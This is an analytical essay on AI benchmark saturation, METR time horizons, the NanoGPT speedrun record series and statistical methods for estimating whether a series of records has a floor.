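Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the period of the forecasts. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, rose from 2.0% to 40.7%. The median forecaster had expected 60% on OSWorld and 40% on FrontierMath. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026. In August 2025, he had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

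| Benchmark and period | Start | End | Fall in log-odds of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 3.5 |
| FrontierMath, January to September 2026 | about 40% | 94% | 3.2 |

Under the 2021 fit, a series of 13 records brings a fall of about 1 with typical steps and 1.9 with average ones. The fall on FrontierMath was 6.6 in less than two years, which would take about 150 records of average size. A single model, OpenAI's o3, raised the score from 2% to 24%, a step of 2.7. Even for a benchmark's first improvement, the fit predicts a step that large only about once in 70. But FrontierMath is famous partly because its scores rose so fast, so it can't show that large jumps have become more common across benchmarks.

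Todd attributes part of his error to the scale he was thinking in. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, which is close to the 0.81 for 10% to 20% and well above the 0.20 for 10% to 12%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98% on the second version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The log-odds of a zero error rate are undefined, so neither decay model allows for a perfect score, however many records are set, even though an AI model can get every item right on a finite test with a correct answer key.

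*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of saturation, covering 60 text benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best that seems attainable. By its index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. The proportion was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation.

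That count of 29 depends heavily on how much noise one allows for. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores, but it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% would count as high saturation, even though the gap is 4.5 ordinary standard errors. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index can also be high when the leading models are tied at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

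These are mostly newer tests than the ones in the 2021 data, so the study doesn't check Erdil and Sevilla's inference benchmark by benchmark, though it does mention that most new models are near the ceiling on ImageNet, the classic test for image classifiers. Together with the scores above, the study supports both of their claims, that benchmarks had a lot of room for improvement and that the pace on any one of them could not last. But their curve did not predict when a benchmark would reach its ceiling, and it would have predicted far slower improvement on FrontierMath than actually occurred.

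### A full test and a limit in ability

A benchmark score may stop rising because models have reached the highest score the test allows or because current models can't do any better. Examining the remaining errors helps to show which. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still failed some of the revised questions, including elementary-school word problems. Faulty answer keys had hidden these weaknesses because people could blame any remaining errors on the test.

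Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a plateau caused by faulty checks for a limit in the models' ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

A test's set-up can affect scores as much as its questions do. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, with the organiser's standard software for running the test, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models. The difference is 6.4 in log-odds, nearly as much as the error rate on FrontierMath has fallen since the start of 2025. A record series that mixed the two set-ups would show a large jump even if the model hadn't changed.

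Harder problems can measure ability that a nearly solved benchmark no longer can. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 open mathematical conjectures, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in a computer-checked language on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved almost all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, scored 3%, and the four other models scored zero. With the best model's error rate at 97%, a new series of records can begin on this benchmark.

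### Scales without a top

Replacing a benchmark with a harder one whenever models approach the maximum score splits the record of progress into many short series. An alternative is to use a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

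Suppose a benchmark consists of a hundred tasks that each take a person an hour. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of them. After a few doublings of the horizon, models complete nearly all of them and the percentage can't rise much further. The horizon itself can keep doubling, provided that somebody supplies longer tasks. (The Epoch Capabilities Index isn't a percentage either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra first with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.)

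Measuring at a 50% success rate also makes faulty questions matter less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon at 99% would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If one task in fifty is broken, no model can reach 99%, but the task length at which a model succeeds half the time barely changes.

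Time-horizon measurements also reach a ceiling when the test has too few tasks that are hard enough for the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the task set. This growing uncertainty is harder to mistake for a limit in ability than the floor in the error rate that appears when a benchmark scored in percentages is saturated.

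A drawback of adding tasks is that it changes old results as well as new ones. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities a model needs for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

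The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

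## Training-time records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Training time is another measure without a maximum score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The contest has produced 93 records, while the longest benchmark series in Erdil and Sevilla's data had 14.

Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), everyone trains a model on eight Nvidia H100 AI processors until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 3.8%. Contestants can change the model, the training method and the code, but not the stream of text. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest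 version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It took 45 minutes to train.

By METR's count, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced the latest record, 6.7 seconds, on 28 October. It is the 93rd if we continue METR's numbering.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
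| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new training algorithm |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | Faster handling of long texts |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes |
| 41 | October 2025 | 2.35 min | A refinement of Muon |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 min | A simpler model design |
| 93 | October 2026 | 6.7 s | A lookup table of phrases |

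After record 21 in January 2025, nobody set another for almost four months. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the contest seemed to have saturated after a 15-fold improvement, before a burst of new records followed.

### Two readings of the trend

A comment on an online forum fits the record as a power of its index, with a slope of -0.80 before record 12 and -0.53 after it. A chatbot wrote the summary of that analysis, which makes it weak evidence, but the contest's own table gives similar slopes of -0.80 for the first 11 records and -0.54 for records 12 to 41. A record that is a pure power of its index has β = -1, so under this fit the improvements shrink as 1/t.

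In July 2026 METR reported instead that the average percentage gain per record had been steady since record 19, which corresponds to a β near 0. Neither result implies a floor on training time, but they imply very different speeds of improvement.

Starting from record 20, at 2.99 minutes, the power law with slope -0.53 predicts 1.46 minutes at record 77, and a constant cut of 1.3% per record predicts 1.42. The actual time was 1.43 minutes, too close to both predictions to favor either. At record 200, the power law predicts 53 seconds and the constant cut predicts 17.

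The two curves can be distinguished long before record 200 by how much each record improves on the last. The power law predicts that this improvement shrinks from 2.6% just after record 20 to 0.7% by record 77, while the other curve predicts a constant 1.3%.

### Refitting the records

Brunborg lists every record time since January 2025, which together with the earlier table in *Modded-NanoGPT* gives the full series. The series needs one correction because, after record 21, the organisers began timing ten previously untimed training steps and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. Retimed under the new rules with newer software, record 21 went from 176 seconds to 180.8. Without the correction, record 22, at 179.4 seconds, would look slower than record 21.

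The table compares the average relative improvement per record with what the power law predicts.

| Records | Start and end | Actual average | Power law, slope -0.53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 to 41 | 180.8 to 140.7 s | 1.25% | 1.77% |
| 41 to 61 | 140.7 to 104.9 s | 1.47% | 1.05% |
| 61 to 81 | 104.9 to 81.8 s | 1.24% | 0.75% |
| 81 to 91 | 81.8 to 67.6 s | 1.91% | 0.62% |

The improvements did not shrink over the 70 steps from record 21 to record 91. Fitting Erdil and Sevilla's rule to these steps gives β = 0.07, with a 95% interval from -0.39 to 0.53. The interval is well above -1, so METR's reading fits these records better.

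Including the early records greatly changes the result. The first 20 steps alone give β = -0.70, and a single line through all 90 gives -0.95, with an interval from -1.15 to -0.75. The latter estimate is close to Erdil and Sevilla's average for video games after fifty records (-0.934), but it describes neither part of this series. The typical improvement was about 10% in the first 20 steps and 1% in the next 70, and fitting one straight line makes this single drop look like a continuous decline.

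A plausible reason for the drop is that contestants first caught up with published research, in large steps, and then had to find most of their improvements themselves. METR classified each record by where its idea came from, and found that the first 20 were mostly based on known techniques, either imported or adapted. Only one of them, Muon, was invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later records.

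The smallest improvements may be unreliable because times vary between machines. To adjust for this, a contestant reruns the old record and the new code on the same hardware, and the organisers subtract the difference from the official time. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds, the rerun took 86.74 and the new code took 86.22, so the new record was 85.58 seconds (86.10 minus 0.52). Later testing also put the loss of at least two of records 22 to 25 at 3.281, just above the target, but the organisers let all four stand because the likely cause was a change they had made themselves.

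### Two records far off both curves

Record 92 cut the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9, and record 93 cut it to 6.7. Together they made training ten times as fast. Brunborg notes that the second cut was larger than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined, and this is also true on the logarithmic scale. The constant-cut curve would have reached 6.7 seconds at about record 270, and the power law at about record 9,900.

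Brunborg's method uses the CPUs, which had been mostly idle while the H100s trained the model, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens (an n-gram) in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that repeats only occasionally, which language models have difficulty learning. Some passages in the test sample, including one from *Moby-Dick*, appear between one and five times in the collection. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model. But most of the total gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

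These two steps are almost certainly not lucky draws from the old distribution. Their relative improvements were about 50 and 170 times the typical improvement in the previous 70 steps. Given the scatter of those 70 steps, they lie 5.0 and 6.6 standard deviations above the trend, where a lognormal distribution has almost no probability. Either the trend broke or the distribution of improvements has a much heavier tail than Erdil and Sevilla's model allows. Adding both steps to the fit raises β from 0.07 to 0.49, which would mean that improvements grow with the index. I would not extrapolate from that fit either, since two points at the end of the series produce nearly all of the change.

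The size of a step also depends on how many changes people submit together. Record 92 combined at least six, including a new optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and a table of n-grams inside the model. Submitted separately, they might have made six records of about 8% each, which would have raised the record index and made the jump look much less dramatic. Record 93 can't be split up this way, because most of its gain seems to come from one idea.

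### What a 1% improvement costs

Each record might take more work than the last, even if the gain per record is steady. METR therefore estimated the labour involved, which came to about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

For the estimate, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them 142 hours and brought a total improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours, which came to 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to match. The 95% interval for that factor is 1.07 to 2.62, so the corrected figure could be from about 11 to 26 hours per 1%.

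Even this range leaves out time spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor put at around 500 hours over the year, across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, slightly more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported working directly on each one.

METR also found no trend in the hours per record, which is the more important claim for forecasting. The interviews partly support it. Neither contributor felt that improvements had become quicker to find, because ideas were becoming scarcer, which offset their growing skill and better tools. The language model's estimates are weaker evidence because they can leave out most of the effort, and so could easily miss a rise in it. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor had spent 40, mostly on reading and on experiments that leave little trace in the code.

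METR expresses the result as an estimate of φ, the difficulty exponent in Jones's law of motion. (METR calls it β, but it is not the decay exponent.) Training speed roughly doubled while the cost of a 1% gain stayed the same, so 2^φ is about 1 and φ is about 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its own figures for the early records support that doubt. Before record 19, a 1% improvement cost about $200, and the later cost is twelve times as high, although part of the difference is that the early figure excludes what outside researchers had already spent developing the imported ideas.

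Record 93 departs from the calculation in the other direction. At 16 hours of work per 1% reduction, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds should take about 2,850 hours, which is more than the 1,650 hours METR estimates everyone spent on the first 82 records combined.

### When AI agents make the attempts

Contributors told METR that most of their time goes into ideas that fail. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by three Yale students, describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds. An AI agent, a model that writes code and runs experiments by itself, can try ideas that fail much more cheaply and can work without breaks. If agents keep getting cheaper and more numerous, the number of attempts could grow exponentially, as blind search requires for a steady flow of records.

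By April 2026 the official history credited four records to agents working with human partners. Each cut the time by between 0.5% and 1.3%, much like recent human records, and METR judged none of the ideas behind them to be deep. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without any human noticing. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from Recursive, a group working on AI that improves AI, had cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

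For a more controlled test, METR started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. In earlier runs from record 12, some models had reproduced later records from their training data. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR compares agents with people by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent achieves as much as the same money spent on human labour. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and above those budgets human labour achieved more for the same money. If a 1% improvement costs $10,000 in human labour, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

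The newer agents gained about the same amount each time their spending doubled. Blind search with β = 0 behaves the same way. By contrast, METR estimates that people gain about the same amount for every hour they work. The agents may have been sampling from a fixed stock of ideas while people kept adding to theirs.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar in about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its agents were very good at tuning and combining methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. Some spent hours on variations of the same settings, so the number of useful attempts grew more slowly than the number of runs.

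Newer models do better on the NanoGPT speedrun. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models made 153 runs without internet access. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients were similar to ones in the literature.

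More attempts also produce more false records. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants in METR's test. The contest requires statistical evidence at the 1% level that a model meets the target loss, so if all 650 variants were exactly at the threshold, six or seven would pass by luck. The two weakest models METR tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress during their runs, but all of it disappeared when METR timed their solutions again.

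### Limits from the chips and from the rules

The eight chips limit how fast a run can do arithmetic. Karpathy's baseline trained 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at eight-bit precision, so eight of them would need nearly eight minutes even with no time lost waiting for data.

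The record fell below eight minutes in November 2024. Every improvement since then has depended on reaching the same loss with less arithmetic, for example by learning from fewer tokens. In 6.7 seconds, the chips can do at most about 1.5% of the baseline's arithmetic. Reaching a loss of 3.28 must take some minimum amount of arithmetic, but nobody knows what it is, so the speed of the chips doesn't give a usable lower limit on the training time.

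Hans Gundlach, who has studied how much cheaper it has become to train a model like GPT-2, thinks such progress must end but may have orders of magnitude left. METR finds it reassuring that, by some measures, efficiency has improved 700-fold since 2019. A large past gain is weak evidence that a large gain remains, because the past gain would be just as large if progress were about to end. The tenfold gain from records 92 and 93 is better evidence, at least that contestants were far from a limit at 67 seconds.

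The rules also limit what counts toward a record. In January 2025 a contestant changed how the text is divided into tokens and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. *Modded-NanoGPT* lists the run as interesting but outside the rules, because the tokens have to stay fixed. Record times also exclude compilation time, which was about seven minutes in late 2025.

Brunborg's lookup table raises a similar question, because it draws on 37 billion tokens while the baseline trained on 10 billion. If the organisers excluded such tables, the record would return to 39.9 seconds, or to 67.56 seconds if they also excluded the n-gram table in record 92.

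## Can a short series show whether there is a floor?

Nobody knows the true floor of a real record series, so it is hard to check what we can learn about it from a fitted exponent. With an invented series, we can choose the floor, fit the power-law model to the first ten or fifty records, and compare the fit with the floor we chose.

### A floor that shows late

Suppose the records follow

R(t) = L + c t^(-k)

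where L is the floor and the distance to it shrinks as a power of the record index. Machine learning researchers often fit this form to learning curves, which plot a model's error rate against the amount of training data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that it often fits well and considers a floor necessary for any challenging real-world problem. One study in the review left the floor out, and a power law was still the best fit on 12 of 14 datasets.

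The relative improvement per record on this curve is

c k t^(-k-1) / R(t)

On logarithmic axes, the numerator has a slope of -(k+1) and the denominator a slope of -k(R(t) - L)/R(t). Subtracting one from the other gives the local decay exponent, which is the slope at a particular t:

-1 - kL/R(t)

The exponent's distance below -1 therefore depends on L/R(t), the floor divided by the current record. The table uses L = 20, c = 80 and k = 0.5.

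| t | Record | Floor's share of the record | Local exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20% | -1.10 |
| 16 | 40 | 50% | -1.25 |
| 100 | 28 | 71% | -1.36 |
| 1,600 | 22 | 91% | -1.45 |
| Limit | 20 | 100% | -1.50 |

At the start, the exponent is only 0.1 below the dividing exponent. In Erdil and Sevilla's ten-record speedrun fit, the average exponent across 25 games has a standard error of 0.11. For a single game the standard error is about 0.44, so a gap of 0.1 would be too small to detect.

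The table understates the problem. Running the paper's regression on the first ten records of this curve, without noise, gives β = -1.01. The rate of improvement drops quickly between record 1 and record 2, and the first step averages over that interval, which makes the fitted line too flat. With an exponent so close to -1, the fitted floor is practically zero, while the true floor is 20. Fifty noiseless records give β = -1.16 and a floor of about 9. A single game's standard error after fifty records is about 0.17, so even then the exponent would be less than one standard error below -1.

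The wrong curve still forecasts well at first. Fitted to ten records, it predicts 44.0 for the 11th, and the true value is 44.1. But it predicts 28.6 for the 50th, where the true value is 31.3, and it falls below the true floor at around record 180.

### A floor behind a steady pace

Now suppose the distance to the floor shrinks exponentially:

R(t) = L + c e^(-gt)

The relative improvement is g(1 - L/R(t)), which stays close to g while the record R(t) is far above the floor L. The local decay exponent is -g t L/R(t), so it starts near zero.

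With a floor of L = 5, c = 105 and g = 0.1, the series starts at 100 and reaches 43.6 at the tenth record. The relative improvement falls only from 0.095 to 0.089, and a noiseless fit gives β = -0.03, which is more than two standard errors above -1, using the standard error for a single game. A forecaster who applied the usual 5% test to series like this, with realistic noise, would reject a floor more often than not, even though they all have one. The local exponent doesn't reach -1 until about record 26, when the record is 12.9 and the floor makes up almost 40% of it.

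The dividing line at -1 between series that stop improving and series that don't applies only if the same power law holds forever. A series with an exponent well above -1 can therefore still have a floor, so the machine learning benchmarks could have floors too, despite their estimated exponent of -0.573.

It is also hard to tell from a short series whether a rising measure has a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. The fit put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the S-curve because METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons and used one parameter fewer. Ge and colleagues accepted that the data alone could not rule out either form.

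An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the fitted ceiling was only a few hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### How far the floor moves when the exponent moves

Even if the power law is exactly right, a small uncertainty in β produces a large uncertainty in the floor. In the ten-record speedrun fit, the 95% interval for the average exponent runs from -1.514 to -1.081. The table shows the exact floor, R₁ exp(-A ζ(-β)), with A fixed at its fitted value of 0.1315.

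| β | Floor, as a share of the first record |
| --- | --- |
| -1.514 | 71% |
| -1.297 (estimate) | 59% |
| -1.081 | 18% |

For a game with a first record of one hour, the floor could be anywhere from 11 to 43 minutes. The estimate of β is in the middle of its interval, but the floor's interval extends much further below its estimate than above it, because the total remaining improvement grows rapidly as β approaches -1.

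Holding A fixed exaggerates the range a little. In a regression like this one, a steeper slope goes with a larger first step, so letting A vary with β narrows the range to about 66% to 25%. Accounting for noise then lowers it to roughly 54% to 12%, because the average step is about 1.5 times the typical one. These figures are for an average over 25 games, and they assume the model is right. The fit to fifty records of the same games has no floor at its average exponent.

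Researchers who fit scaling laws have run into the same difficulty. A scaling law relates a language model's loss to its size, training data or computing power, usually as a floor plus one or more power laws. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fitted four published datasets at least as well as the standard method's curve. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. The least optimistic curve put the computing needed to reach a given loss at 14 to 146 times the most optimistic curve's estimate.

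Part of that disagreement arose because the standard method doesn't always find the best fit, but better fitting doesn't eliminate it. In an artificial dataset, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the nearly optimal curves, and their algorithm finds guaranteed limits on that range. It divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest possible error in each box, and discards the boxes that can't contain a good fit.

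A short series can be ambiguous because a higher floor with a steeper approach can look much like a lower floor with a slower one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six language models with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), raising the assumed floor from 1.55 to 1.85 changed one exponent and left the other coefficients almost unchanged.

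*On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that a forecaster who guesses the floor, subtracts it and fits a straight line to what remains on logarithmic axes needs an extremely accurate guess. On the invented curve with a floor of 20, the distance to the floor shrinks with an exponent of -0.5. Between records 100 and 1,000, a forecaster who guessed 18 would measure an exponent of -0.34, and one who guessed 22 would measure -1.05.

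### When the slope changes late

A series can also follow one power law for a while and then bend, which statisticians call a broken power law. *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) describes the learning curves of image classifiers this way. With very little training data, a classifier only guesses. With more data, its loss falls as a power law, and beyond a certain amount it stops improving. A fit to the middle stretch can't show where that stretch will end.

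After the bend, a forecaster needs many more records to measure the new slope, because the logarithm of the record index changes little from one record to the next late in a series. With the noise in the fifty-record speedrun fit, the slope's standard error is about 0.5 over the first ten steps and about 4 over ten steps starting at record 30. Measuring the later slope as precisely as a single game's ten-record slope would take about sixty steps after the bend.

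The latest points also provide most of the information about the limit. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* estimated its uncertainty by refitting random resamples of the training runs, and when a resample omitted the largest models, no other data constrained that end of the curve. A change in trend is also hard to detect when there is too little data from before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up after reasoning models arrived, but one benchmark, WeirdML V2, had only about a year of earlier data, so the test on it had little statistical power.

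### The choice of scale

If an error rate starts at 90% and falls by a tenth of its value with every record, its decay exponent depends on how we measure the steps.

| Scale | Exponent between the first and tenth steps |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 0 |
| Percentage points | -0.41 |
| Log-odds | -0.68 |

Using the logarithm of the error rate or its log-odds leads to the same conclusion about whether a floor exists, because the two are nearly equal when the error rate is small. But they can give very different exponents for a short series that starts at a high error rate.

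Raw units, such as seconds or percentage points, are worse because the dividing exponent no longer shows whether there is a floor. Any series that stays above zero can fall only a finite amount in total, so its raw steps must eventually shrink faster than 1/t on average, with or without a floor. For example, records that follow 100 t^(-0.1) fall toward zero, yet their raw steps shrink with an exponent of -1.1. Changing units can even alter the apparent type of curve. Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that an exponential curve for the time a task takes can become S-shaped if we plot speed instead.

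Equal steps on a logarithmic scale may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises with task length between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than those from the method they started with.

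*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes the objection further, arguing that a benchmark that can only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another, can't show whether progress is speeding up or stalling. This seems right for many benchmark scores. It applies less to speedruns and training times, where a forecaster wants to know the time itself.

### Long series and lucky records

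The 50-record minimum for the speedrun data may have excluded games that reached a floor early. Suppose record times in two games follow 20 + 80/√t and 20 + 80/t, where t is the record number, and the clock shows tenths of a second. Both series start at 100 and approach 20, but the improvements become too small for the clock to show after about 54 records in the first and 28 in the second. A 50-record minimum would therefore exclude the second series, which gets close to its floor sooner. Researchers cause a similar problem when they abandon a benchmark as scores approach the maximum, because the series then ends just where a floor would show.

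Chance can produce a convincing record series without any progress. If 200 AI systems all had a true error rate of 10% on some type of question, and each were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, their measured error rates would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On average, the tests would produce six records, counting the first result, and bring the best error rate down to about 7.4%. The improvements from one record to the next would tend to shrink, much as they do in real series. A later system would then need a true improvement of more than two percentage points to have an even chance of setting a record.

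*An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) describes a related bias. If researchers fit a curve to noisy error estimates and force it never to rise, they limit errors in one direction but not the other, so the curve is too low on average. A record series has this constraint by definition. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) mentions the same weakness in swimming's official points system, which scores each swim against the current world record, itself a random extreme.

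### Pooling series that differ

Suppose half of a group of games have β = -0.6 and the other half have β = -1.4, all with A = 0.1. Only the games with β = -1.4 have a floor, at about 73% of the first record. If we average the logarithms of the games' improvements, the fitted exponent is exactly -1, which is not the exponent of any game. If we average the improvements themselves, the slope starts at -1 but flattens to -0.62 by record 100, because the games with a floor contribute almost nothing by then.

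Pooling series of unequal length also distorts the curve. If the series that approach a floor stop early, only the others contribute to the later part of the pooled curve, which then flattens even when researchers average logarithms. This matters more for the machine learning benchmarks, which have between 3 and 13 improvements each, than for the speedrun fits, which use the same number of records from every game.

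Averaging can also turn exponential curves into a power law, as it did in the research on practice. Novikov notes that the average is exactly a power law if the curves' rates follow a gamma distribution (a common family of skewed distributions for positive quantities). Differences between learners, between the situations they meet or between the components of an error can all produce the same curve. Novikov concludes that we can't tell from the curve's shape which of these produced it.

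A random effects model works better than a plain average, but the floor it estimates for a game with only ten records may depend mostly on the other games' records.

### A forecasting procedure

Results that didn't set records add far more information about a limit than a few more records would, so a forecaster should look for them before fitting anything. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) argue that extrapolating the record series alone is inaccurate because it uses so little data. They used 25,244 times by 5,618 men, with up to five per runner, and estimated the fastest possible time as 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower bound of 9.49. The record is 9.58. Allowing for differences between runners cut the variance of the estimate by about 35%.

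That precision depends on the assumption that a limit exists. Einmahl and He define the limit as the fastest time possible under present conditions, so it doesn't cover the kinds of changes in technique and equipment that have overturned other limits in sport. For women, with about half as much data, the estimated bound was 10.20 seconds, compared with a record of 10.49.

The next step is to choose a scale and fit several rival forms on it, including at least the power law for improvements, a power law with an explicit floor, and an exponential approach to a floor. A long series may also justify a curve with one break. A close fit to past records is not enough to choose between these forms. Berthelot and colleagues took the close fit of their levelling-off curves (average adjusted r² of 0.91) as evidence against a linear trend, but each curve covered only nine records on average.

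A better test is to hide the latest records, refit each form to the earlier ones and compare their forecasts with the hidden records. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) did this for the waits between people's repeated attempts at a goal, hiding the last wait in each series. A power law predicted that wait best more often than an exponential or a straight line did. Hiding one observation guards against overfitting, but it tests only the forecast of the next step. Hiding a longer block, perhaps the last third of the series, would be a better test for a floor.

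Even that may not show whether there is a floor. On the invented curve with a floor of 20, the fit to ten records predicted the fiftieth with an error of about 9%, and noise like that in speedruns would move the fiftieth record by more than that. The comparison needs many series, with the results for each kept separate because pooling would hide the differences.

If several forms forecast the hidden records about equally well, the forecaster should refit them to the whole series and report the lowest and highest floors they allow, including "no floor" if one of them has none. Their forecasts for the next few records will usually be similar enough that an average is good enough.

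Outside knowledge can narrow the range of plausible floors. An audit of a benchmark's answer key can show how many points a correct model would lose, and the rules of a contest can make part of the time impossible to save. It is safer to use such facts as bounds than to subtract an estimated floor before fitting, because a slightly wrong estimate causes errors. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the tool-assisted run gives a far more precise candidate for the floor than any curve fitted to the record times could.
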